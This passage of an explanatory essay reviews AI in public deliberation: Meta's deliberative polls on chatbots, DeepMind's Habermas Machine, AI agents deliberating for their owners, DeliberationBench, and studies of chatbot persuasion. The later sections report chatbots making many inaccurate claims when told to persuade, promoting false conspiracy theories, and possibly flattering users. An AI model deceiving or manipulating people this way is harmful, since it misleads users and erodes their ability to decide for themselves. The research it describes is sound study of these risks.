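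The page describes the poll's design but not its results, and the design alone shows two problems. First, the Colorado groups were small. With 52 participants and 67 controls, their answers would have to differ by about 18 percentage points after the event for us to be confident that the gap wasn't due to chance. Second, participants judged particular clauses of a law that the state replaced within nine months of the poll. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the law faced a federal lawsuit and that a working group's proposal became the basis for a narrower one. Participants' views on what someone deserves when an algorithm rejects their job application should have stayed more relevant. Organisers who want lasting results should ask about principles as well as specific clauses.

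### Norway and the warmer view of AI

In Norway, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held a deliberative poll on three uses of AI by public authorities: deciding where refugees should settle, assigning people to a welfare-to-work programme, and granting parole. According to an abstract on a Stanford CDDRL page, participants became more supportive of these uses after learning about the cases. The study had a control group and surveyed people before and after, so it is better evidence that learning increases support than the many surveys in which people who know more about AI also like it more.

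The abstract attributes the change to knowledge, but the design does not quite support this. Participants also talked to each other and spent time at an event about AI, and either could have made them more supportive. More support also does not mean better judgement. On parole, for example, people may reasonably become more favourable to an algorithm if they learn that it predicts reoffending more accurately than a tired official, and less favourable if they learn that its errors fall mostly on one group. The result could therefore depend on which fact a briefing emphasises.

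Participants in the polls sponsored by Meta also became more positive about AI. In all ten national samples polled between 2023 and 2025, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. In the United States it rose from 50 to 54 per cent in 2023 and from 38 to 47 per cent in 2025. The second American sample finished below where the first had started, which suggests that two years of news about AI changed opinion more than either event did.

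People became more positive about AI in general but less permissive about some uses of it. In 2023, participants in all four countries became more hostile to chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. Americans who discussed AI glasses came to see them as slightly more useful, but became much less favorable to having no rules for them. Norwegians may likewise have accepted AI in parole decisions only on certain conditions. Averaging these answers into a single score for support would hide these differences, which a regulator needs to know.

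### When the sponsor sets the questions

An obvious objection to these polls is that a company with a product to sell chooses the subject, pays for the event and decides what to do with the result. Meta says it picks topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to have several possible solutions. It also chose the four countries for the 2023 poll. This doesn't necessarily bias the answers, but it limits what participants can say.

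In all three proposals on past conversations, the chatbot uses those conversations. Participants could reject each proposal, but they couldn't vote for a chatbot that forgets. The nearest alternative came under a different question, where 65 per cent of Americans supported giving priority to standard answers that don't rely on user data. On the same question, 71 per cent supported using people's online activity with their permission, so at least 35 per cent must have supported both. They may have wanted standard answers as the default and personal ones for those who ask, or they may have found each proposal appealing on its own. Participants never had to choose between standard and personal answers as the default, although that choice is what matters most to a company that profits from personal data.

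Sponsors can also choose what to emphasise. The Stanford summary of the 2024 poll on agents leads with transparency, consent and data security. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the results suggest that the public "supports a vision for personalized AI", with suitable limits, and connects this to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence". Both accounts fit the findings, since participants supported agents that remember them if users had control. But readers would expect a company to go ahead after reading Meta's account and to slow down after reading Stanford's.

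The steady rise in goodwill towards AI could also reflect sponsorship. People may think better of an industry that has spent a weekend listening to their opinions, much as participants at Europolis came to think better of the EU. In the poll on AI glasses, one in five participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Some of the goodwill may also come from trying the technology and finding it useful. In the 2023 poll, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points.

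Outside review of the materials is the usual answer to concerns about sponsors' influence. For the joint poll on agents, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics at two Indian institutions reviewed the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them answered participants' questions. Having six sponsors also makes it harder to tilt the agenda towards one company's product, though all six have an interest in people using agents. Reviewers are more likely to catch a slanted answer in a briefing than a missing question, unless the organisers ask them to propose questions.

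Publication is a stronger protection. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) says Meta released the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in advance, in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, to publish the joint poll's findings. Full tables let anyone check a sponsor's summary. For example, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. The tables support this, with 74 to 84 per cent in favour across the four countries. But 67 to 78 per cent were already in favour before the weekend began, so Meta could have learned the same thing from a short survey.

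Publishing the results doesn't oblige a company to act on them. Meta says the 2023 poll guided features such as notices that tell users about AI activity, informed its strategy on chatbot memory and helped a design team choose a more neutral default for its agents. Its clearest example of a product change is "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in public spaces. Meta says an earlier poll on bullying in virtual worlds played a direct role in adding it. For AI glasses, Meta says only that product teams receive briefings.

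These are the company's own accounts, and they don't show what it would have done otherwise. The company also gives up fairly little by adding notices and neutral defaults. A better test of influence would be a popular recommendation that might drive users away. In all four countries, between 73 and 78 per cent of participants wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance, and that view remained almost unchanged after the weekend. Before its next poll, a sponsor could publish the rule it plans to adopt on each question and the level of support that would change its plan. It could then explain any decision to go ahead regardless, as OpenAI did when it rejected its participants' wish for tailored political content.

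## The Habermas Machine: group statements without a group discussion

The deliberative polls on AI took a weekend, and participants could only rate proposals that others had written. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that helps a small group approve a statement of its own in about 15 minutes. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who described the ideal speech situation. In this form of AI-mediated deliberation, participants write to the software and never to one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

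### From five opinions to one statement

The process for each question runs as follows:

1. About five people each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A large language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
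4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats this simulated election until it has several winners to show people.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that choice. The language model uses the critiques to write revised candidates, and the group ranks the best of those.
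7. Everyone says whether they prefer the original statement or the revised one.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses data from one of the experiments, reports that participants see four statements in each round.

DeepMind trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how they had ranked statements. The second model gives each statement a score r for each person, such that

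chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r for A − r for B))

Suppose three people consider whether a chatbot should tell users how much of a medicine to take. Ana wants it to answer freely, Ben wants it to add a warning, and Cara, who fears overdoses, would rather it said nothing. Statement A is that the chatbot should give doses with a warning. Statement B is that it should quote only the official leaflet and refer all other questions to a pharmacist.

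| Person | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted choice | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 1.6 | A | 60% |
| Ben | 1.8 | 1.5 | A | 57% |
| Cara | −1.5 | 0.9 | B | 8% |

The machine uses the Schulze method. With two candidates, this is a simple majority vote, so A wins by two to one. With more candidates, the method picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Otherwise, it compares the strength of chains of victories. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16.

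Statement B has the higher average score, at 1.33 compared with 0.77, because Cara strongly dislikes A while the other two only slightly prefer A to B. A machine that averaged scores would have picked B. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), defends rankings on the grounds that one person's strength of feeling may not be comparable with another's, and that averaging rewards people who exaggerate.

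Rankings also leave out how unsure the model is. If the percentages in the table are right, there is only a 38 per cent chance that at least two of the three people would prefer A, so the simulated election has picked A even though it would probably lose a real election. The participants' own vote can correct this, but only if B is among the statements they see. The 2026 essay suggests taking the model's uncertainty into account when combining the rankings.

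Cara can now object that people in pain skip warnings. A revised statement might say that the chatbot should give the leaflet's dose with a warning and refer anything unusual to a pharmacist. This would give Cara most of what she wanted while Ana and Ben lose little.

### Against human mediators

In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay for statements that the group liked best. The other members compared each mediator's statement with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. Neither the machine nor the human mediators could revise their statements in response to critiques.

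This modest lead over amateurs doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Its ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The practical advantage is speed, since the machine takes seconds to do a job that took people several minutes.

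The critiques made a clearer difference. In three experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then showed them some statements generated with the critiques and some generated without them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher. This is good evidence that the second round, which takes only a few minutes, produces a statement that participants like better.

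### How much division fell

The researchers also asked people before and after each session whether they agreed with a position on each question. They measured agreement within a group as

group agreement = |share who agree − share who disagree|

In the same three experiments, agreement rose by about 8 points on average, on a scale where a five-person group scores 60 if it splits four to one and 100 if it is unanimous. One person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one such move in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

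Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a direct exchange of views, but participants could not reply to each other. The experiment shows that the machine increases agreement more than reading other people's opinions does, but it doesn't compare the machine with a conversation. These participants also wrote no critiques, which could explain part of the difference. However, groups that preferred a human mediator's statement also converged, without any critiques. People may therefore converge because they consider a common text, whoever wrote it.

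Participants' reports suggest that much of the benefit came from the wording. They said their view had not changed in 60 per cent of rounds, but in 67 per cent they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. They must therefore have said both in at least 27 per cent of rounds, apparently keeping their view but preferring the machine's wording. This is unsurprising, since they had typed their original opinions in five minutes.

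### What the minority got

A machine that seeks approval could win most votes by ignoring dissenters. To check for this, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into a position on a line from disagreement to agreement, using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers. They then estimated the weight w in

position of statement = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

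Minorities made up 29 per cent of the group on average. Their weight in the first statements was 0.29, matching their share of the group, and it rose to 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority stood at 0.8 and the minority at 0.2, the statement would move from about 0.63 to 0.58, a small but real concession to the minority. The measure is fairly rough, because a person's position on the line accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own agreement.

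While the text moved towards the minority, people more often moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Perhaps people in the minority felt heard and so found it easier to accept the majority's position. They may also have given way because they could see they were outnumbered. The researchers found no sign that seeing more statements on the majority's side moved people further towards it, which counts against repetition as the cause but leaves both explanations open.

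### Two hundred people and nine questions

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a final test, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that selects members for citizens' assemblies, drew 200 people to match the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and considered three questions each time. DeepMind called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no experts and no fact-finding phase. Participants spent three hours on nine questions, compared with the forty hours that the Snohomish members spent on a single subject.

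Agreement rose within groups much as before. On five of the nine questions, opinion across the groups also shifted in one direction. The table shows the percentage in favour.

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
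| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75 | 80 |

The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the rest. Views on Brexit did not move. The shifts don't all favour one political side, which is some reassurance that the machine wasn't introducing a slant. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups whose statements leaned further towards a position did not move significantly further towards it. But comparing groups is a poor way to detect a slant that all their statements share.

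The study can't show whether the 12-point change on asylum lasted, because the researchers took the final ratings at the end of each session. A lasting change of that size after a quarter of an hour would be remarkable. In Dallas, most of the overall shift from a whole weekend had disappeared ten months later. The assembly also had no control group, and some participants may have adjusted their second rating to match a statement they had just endorsed.

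### Later tests

These results are more than three years old and come from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Newer models write much better, but that alone might not make them better mediators. With instructions but no special training, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, did worse than the researchers' trained version of Chinchilla. The 2026 essay attributes the difference mainly to Chinchilla's training on people's rankings.

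Later studies have put newer models into live conversations, with mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 with no AI facilitator and with each of two kinds, and they felt about equally heard in all three conditions. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) is more favourable. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on the study's measure after messages from an AI mediator, but did not fall significantly with a human mediator or with none. When a dispute left room for both sides to gain, the AI mediator also helped them find a better joint outcome.

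Calming a quarrel is useful, but it is a different task from writing a statement about prisons that five strangers will accept. Neither study repeats the original experiment with a current model, so it is unclear how much the 2023 figures understate what such a system could do now.

### What the fifteen minutes contain

The Habermas Machine keeps two important parts of deliberation. People give reasons, first for their own opinion and then for their objections to the group's statement, and the statement changes in response. Everyone also gets the same time to write, so a confident speaker can't dominate the session.

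The Habermas Machine leaves out most other parts of deliberation. Participants never learn who holds which view or why, except through the machine's summary. They get no balanced briefing and can't question an expert. Judged by Luskin and colleagues' four conditions for deliberation, the machine does reasonably well at including more than one side, but participants don't respond to one another at all. If all five participants wrongly believe that a drug is harmless, the machine may well write a clear and popular statement saying so. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check facts and recommend using it only within a larger process.

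The 2026 essay suggests that an AI system could answer participants' questions from a set of vetted documents, or help them clarify their views before they write, much as the chatbot in the study by Li and colleagues did. The essay warns that one-to-one coaching carries a greater risk of manipulation. A simpler remedy would be to give the machine to people who have already been briefed and heard from an expert panel. An assembly like Snohomish County's, which had little time to edit each proposal, could use the help with drafting.

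### Approval as the target

Several critics object to the goal of agreement itself. Wichers argues in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, published in *Noema* magazine, that the designers built the system to move people towards agreement and then counted agreement as success. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) likewise finds that the design overrates agreement. Habermas disowned the project too. He told the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name seemed to be there for promotion, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025).

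Wichers is right about approval but only partly right about convergence. DeepMind trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, so high endorsement shows mainly that the training worked. It did not train the system to change people's positions, so the fall in division is a separate finding. But neither finding shows that anyone ended up with better reasons for their views. For example, a statement that chatbots should "respect privacy while remaining useful" would win wide approval without resolving any disagreement.

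In their essay, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean consensus. They use the term for whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They stress that the machine's statements are proposals for people to debate, amend or reject, but concede that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce short, bland text.

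This is a good answer for a system that does report disagreements. A developer would learn more from "four of us would allow this and one fears overdoses" than from a smooth compromise. But the model that predicts rankings favors whatever people like to read, and they may not like reading that they failed to agree. The experiments measured whether people endorsed the statements, but not whether they could afterwards explain an opponent's reasons or apply the statement to a new case. It would be fairly easy to test the latter by asking each member privately whether the group's statement allows a chatbot to do a particular thing. If five people who all endorsed the statement gave different answers, they agreed on less than their endorsements suggested.

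### Trust in a neutral machine

People may also approve a statement because they think a machine doesn't take sides. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned it. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their point that different voting procedures "can generate very different collective choices from the same inputs". For Ana, Ben and Cara, a majority vote picks statement A and an average picks B, and neither method is neutral between Cara and the other two.

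Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so their ratings could reflect the label as well as the text. The label can put people off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't show them any AI-written statements, so we don't know how they would have rated one. Researchers could settle much of this by showing people identical statements randomly credited to a person or a machine.

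Tessler and colleagues answer this objection only indirectly in their 2026 essay, and they worry more about people distrusting the machine than trusting it too much. They propose explaining how the system works and showing participants its predictions of their rankings so that participants can correct mistakes. They regard the voting rule as an advantage because organisers can see it and change it, for instance to give minorities more weight.

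Correcting predictions would help someone whose opinion the machine has misread, but not Cara, whose preferences it predicted correctly and whose statement lost because of the voting rule. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on a range of critics for the demand that participants be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. An organiser could meet part of this demand by showing the group which statements would have won under two or three other rules. If the same statement wins under all of them, the choice of rule hardly matters. If not, the group should decide which rule it wants before it sees the results.

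### People who never answer one another

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra doubts that the process is deliberation at all. He imagines people in separate pods who talk only to the machine, and points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other. Palomo Hernández also objects that the design reduces people to writing and rating opinions.

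Tessler and colleagues accept that participants lose chances to build trust and empathy, but say that people can be frank without fearing disapproval. In surveys after the 2023 sessions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The essay leaves open whether personal contact leads to better proposals, or to proposals that people will keep supporting.

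Privacy is less of an advantage if social pressure does little harm in ordinary discussion, as Luskin and colleagues found in deliberative polls. The loss of contact may matter more for some purposes than others. In Dallas, supporters of each party warmed to the other over a weekend together, which is unlikely to happen in 15 minutes of typing alone. But a developer that wants wording for a rule on medical advice has less need for participants to warm to each other.

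The essay's other reply is that a discussion can't include everyone a decision affects. Its example has 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. Participants could inspect all 111 statements.

This plan could give minority views too little weight when the machine combines the tables' statements. Suppose one resident in ten holds a certain view, and each table has one of them. Each table's statement might give that view a little weight, but no table would hold it as its own position, so no table is likely to write a critique defending it. In the small experiments, critiques raised the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36. Letting individuals as well as tables write critiques at every stage would help. DeepMind has only tested groups of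 up to five, so we don't know how serious the problem would be.

### Habermolt: sending an AI representative

The Habermas Machine still takes each person 15 minutes per question. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that takes much less of people's time. An AI agent interviews its owner and stores what it learns in a text file. The agent then joins deliberations on its own, writes an opinion for the owner and ranks statements that the agents themselves proposed. The Schulze method again picks the winner. Owners can edit or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, and they get a weekly email request to check the submission that seems most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

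The opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, opinions on the same question averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their owners about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memory files didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

Low and colleagues suggest that the agents' opinions may reflect the language model's tendencies instead of their owners' views. That is plausible, though only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people interviewed may have had more unusual views to begin with. If the suggestion is right, the output of 1,000 agents could be closer to one opinion in 1,000 slightly different wordings, and a larger sample would not help.

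The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the site's deliberations. Two AI models judged whether each statement represented the agents better than a simple one-prompt summary did. They preferred the site's method in 62 and 93 per cent of the comparisons they could decide. But its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily a policymaker could act on them, where 2 means a direction without specifics. A prompt that asked for specific proposals scored 3.9 and 2.9. This fits the critics' worry that trying to please everyone makes statements vaguer.

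The judges are poor substitutes for the owners. One preferred the specific statement to the simple summary in 26 per cent of comparisons and the other in 87 per cent, so they plainly disagreed about what represents someone. Low and colleagues did not ask the owners whether they endorsed the winning statements. The nearest evidence is that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but people who use an agent to save time are also unlikely to check its work.

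A proper test would have a few hundred owners write their own opinions and rank the statements before seeing what their agents had done. If the same statements won, the agents would be representing the owners well as a group, but they would only be reproducing views the owners already held. Even if the agents had exchanged arguments, the owners would not have heard them, so a developer looking for considered judgements would still need the owners themselves to deliberate.

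## Ten-minute AI conversations: deliberation or manipulation

Unlike the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group but never argues with anyone, an ordinary chatbot can argue with people. In ten minutes it can explain a proposed rule, answer questions and raise objections, for thousands of people at once. It can also persuade them to give a particular answer. People's opinions may change in either case, so an organiser who looks only at the change can't tell whether the chatbot helped people think or steered them.

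### Comparing chats with weekend polls

*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls to judge how chatbots influence opinion. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that a balanced briefing, a discussion and questions to experts are a fair way to change someone's mind. There is some reason to trust a chatbot's influence if it shifts opinion in the same direction as that process did, and reason to worry if it shifts opinion in the opposite direction.

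The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each to rate, from 0 to 10, proposals on one of 12 topics. They randomly assigned about three-quarters to discuss the topic with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). The rest talked to the same models about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterward, everyone rated the proposals again.

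The 65 proposals came from four earlier polls: the 2019 weekend in Dallas, the later polls on climate and on democratic reform, and the American part of Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots. For each proposal, the researchers calculated the net change in ratings separately for the people who chatted and the people in the original poll. They then checked whether the proposals that gained most in the polls also tended to gain most in the chats.

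This comparison ignores the size of the shifts. Suppose three proposals moved by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.6 in a poll and by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.3 in chats. The match would be perfect, although the chats moved opinion only half as far. It would also be perfect if the chats moved opinion by +0.9, +0.5 and +0.1, even though the chatbot would then have made people more favourable to all three proposals, including the one that the poll's participants turned against.

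The researchers found a positive association for the 29 proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and for the 36 on chatbots (p = 0.01). They found none among the people who talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so the association came from discussing the topic.

A p-value measures how surprising a pattern would be if there were no real link, not how strong the link is. With this many proposals, an ordinary correlation test would give p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 for correlations of about 0.43 and 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations of that size are moderate, and the polls' shifts would account for a bit less than a fifth of the variation in the chats' shifts. A proposal that gained more than average in the polls would also have gained more than average in the chats about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

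The true link could be stronger, because random error in both sets of shifts hides part of it. But the evidence for it could be weaker than the p-values suggest, because three of the proposals concern ranked-choice voting, in congressional, state and local elections, and are nearly the same question. The polls' own shifts are also an imperfect standard. In Meta's poll, about half of the significant changes were no longer significant after comparison with people who had stayed at home.

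The chatbots' results could also match the polls' because both moved people to the left. Opinion moved left on four of the five subjects in Dallas, and almost every shift in the climate poll favoured more action. A chatbot that nudged everyone to the left would therefore match those polls on many proposals without giving anyone a good reason. The proposals on taxes and benefits are a partial check on this, because opinion on the economy moved right in Dallas. The proposals on chatbots are another, because most have no obvious left-wing or right-wing position. The models may also have been trained on the polls' published results. Repeating the test with polls held after the models were trained would rule that out.

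Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points for the political proposals and 1.30 points for the chatbot proposals, compared with about 2 points in the 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues examined. A ten-minute conversation moved people roughly half as far as an entire deliberative poll, though some of the movement in both cases comes from people answering inconsistently.

### The same average for different reasons

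The gap between the average Republican and the average Democrat narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02), but after the chats it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.71).

An invented example shows how the averages can match when the gaps don't:

| | Republicans | Democrats | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After a poll | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
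| After chats | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

Support rises by half a point in both the poll and the chats, so *DeliberationBench* would record a perfect match on this proposal. In the poll, however, all of the change comes from sceptics, perhaps because somebody answered an objection that only they had. In the chats, everyone's support rises a little, including that of people who already liked the proposal.

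Opinions also spread out after the chats. The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the chatbot proposals, while in the original polls it had fallen by 0.13. But the increase after policy chats was not significantly larger than that after chats about travel (p = 0.07), so talking about policy may not have caused it.

The researchers suggest that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why the chats didn't bring people closer together, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that nobody in the conversation disagreed with the user. In a deliberative poll, a Republican worried about the cost of a policy hears from a Democrat who would benefit from it, and both hear the same experts. A person alone with a chatbot chooses the questions and may never ask one that would challenge her views.

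Even if the averages, the gaps and the spread all matched, people might have changed their minds for different reasons. Suppose a poll and a chatbot both raise support for letting chatbots remember past conversations by half a point. The poll's participants may have heard that users can delete their history, while the chatbot may have given its users an invented statistic about how much time the feature saves. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a plain-language account of the benchmark, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that models could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by telling only one side. They therefore want others to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance.

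They also advise against training models to score well on it. This is sensible because a developer could get a high score by teaching its model which way opinion moved in each poll and rewarding it for pushing users the same way. Users would then reach the conclusions of a deliberation without having deliberated. The benchmark is more useful for detecting problems. A correlation that is near zero or negative would be a reason to read the conversations and find out what went wrong.

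### Informing, persuading and manipulating

To judge the conversation itself, an organiser needs a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on which views people end up holding. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies influence by how it works. It uses "persuasion" for any attempt to shape a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

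Informing is more modest than persuading or manipulating because it doesn't try to lead people to a conclusion. For example, people might be asked whether a chatbot should tell users how much of a medicine to take. An assistant informs them if it explains how often overdoses happen and how many people have trouble reaching a pharmacist. It persuades them if it uses the same facts to argue for caution. It manipulates them if it falsely claims that nearly everyone else has already voted for caution.

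An appeal to emotion can be rational or manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that feelings can properly inform a decision, so a story about a fatal overdose may be a good reason for caution. It becomes manipulative if the assistant uses it to keep people from asking how common such deaths are. Many conversations mix rational and manipulative elements, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice.

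They also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. In their view, manipulation does some harm even if the person ends up with a sensible view, because it fails to respect her ability to decide for herself. Rational persuasion can still have a bad outcome if important information is missing. In their example, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal, but nobody knows the child is allergic to an ingredient. In a consultation, an organiser can check only the process, because nobody knows what each participant would think after full consideration.

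A briefing that is true but one-sided is a hard case for this definition. Suppose a developer asks the public whether its chatbot should remember past conversations by default. The assistant tells participants that memory saves them from repeating themselves and makes answers more relevant, and that they can turn it off. It never mentions that hackers might steal the stored conversations or that a court might order the company to hand them over. Every statement is a relevant fact, so the briefing looks like rational persuasion.

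Whether the briefing is manipulative depends largely on what participants think they are getting. If a speaker at a debate made the same three points, nobody would feel deceived, because the audience expects the other side to reply. But people in a consultation usually expect to hear the main arguments on both sides. If a partial selection seems complete, they form a false belief about the state of the argument, even though each fact is true. By that standard, the briefing misrepresents information and is manipulative.

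The developer here knows about the risks from hackers and courts, whereas nobody knew about the allergy in the case of the allergic child. A model could leave out the same risks without anyone intending it to, because its training made it enthusiastic about useful features. Philosophers may call that bias instead of manipulation, but an organiser should treat the two alike, since participants lose the same information. One check is to show some participants afterwards what the briefing left out and ask whether they feel misled.

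### What happens when researchers tell a chatbot to persuade

The six models in DeliberationBench had no instructions to push a view. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had such instructions. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, then estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination.

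| | Average across conditions | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the assigned position, in points out of 100 | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| The same, among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Checkable factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of those claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

These effects are large for a conversation of a few minutes. Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition and between six and seven in the most persuasive condition.

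The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point. Falsehoods didn't seem to help much in themselves, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary information prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims.

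This makes it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Twenty-two claims in nine minutes is about one every 25 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them. People may instead conclude that a side with so much evidence must be right. A model can exploit this mental shortcut without flattering or frightening anyone, and its stream of facts still looks like an appeal to reason.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift in their opinions remained. About half of the larger shifts in the American poll on democratic reform lasted three months. Opinions formed in a balanced process may therefore last somewhat better, but the two studies differ too much for a close comparison. Persistence can't be the test of good influence if a model arguing for an assigned side also produces lasting shifts.

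Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The figures show the average change in belief on a 0-to-100 scale.

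| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the first two versions of the model were about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one, although very large changes of mind were more common when they argued against a theory. The standard version's safeguards made little difference, but GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model that the researchers also tested, almost always refused to promote the theories.

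The last row is more relevant to an AI-assisted consultation, because no reputable organiser would use a chatbot that lies. Telling the model to be accurate cut its power to promote the theories by about two-thirds and hardly reduced its power to correct them. The model still raised belief by 4.6 points. About 6 per cent of its main checkable claims were still false, somewhat less than one per conversation, and these may explain part of the rise. The rest is probably due to claims that were true but one-sided, which an instruction to be accurate does not prevent.

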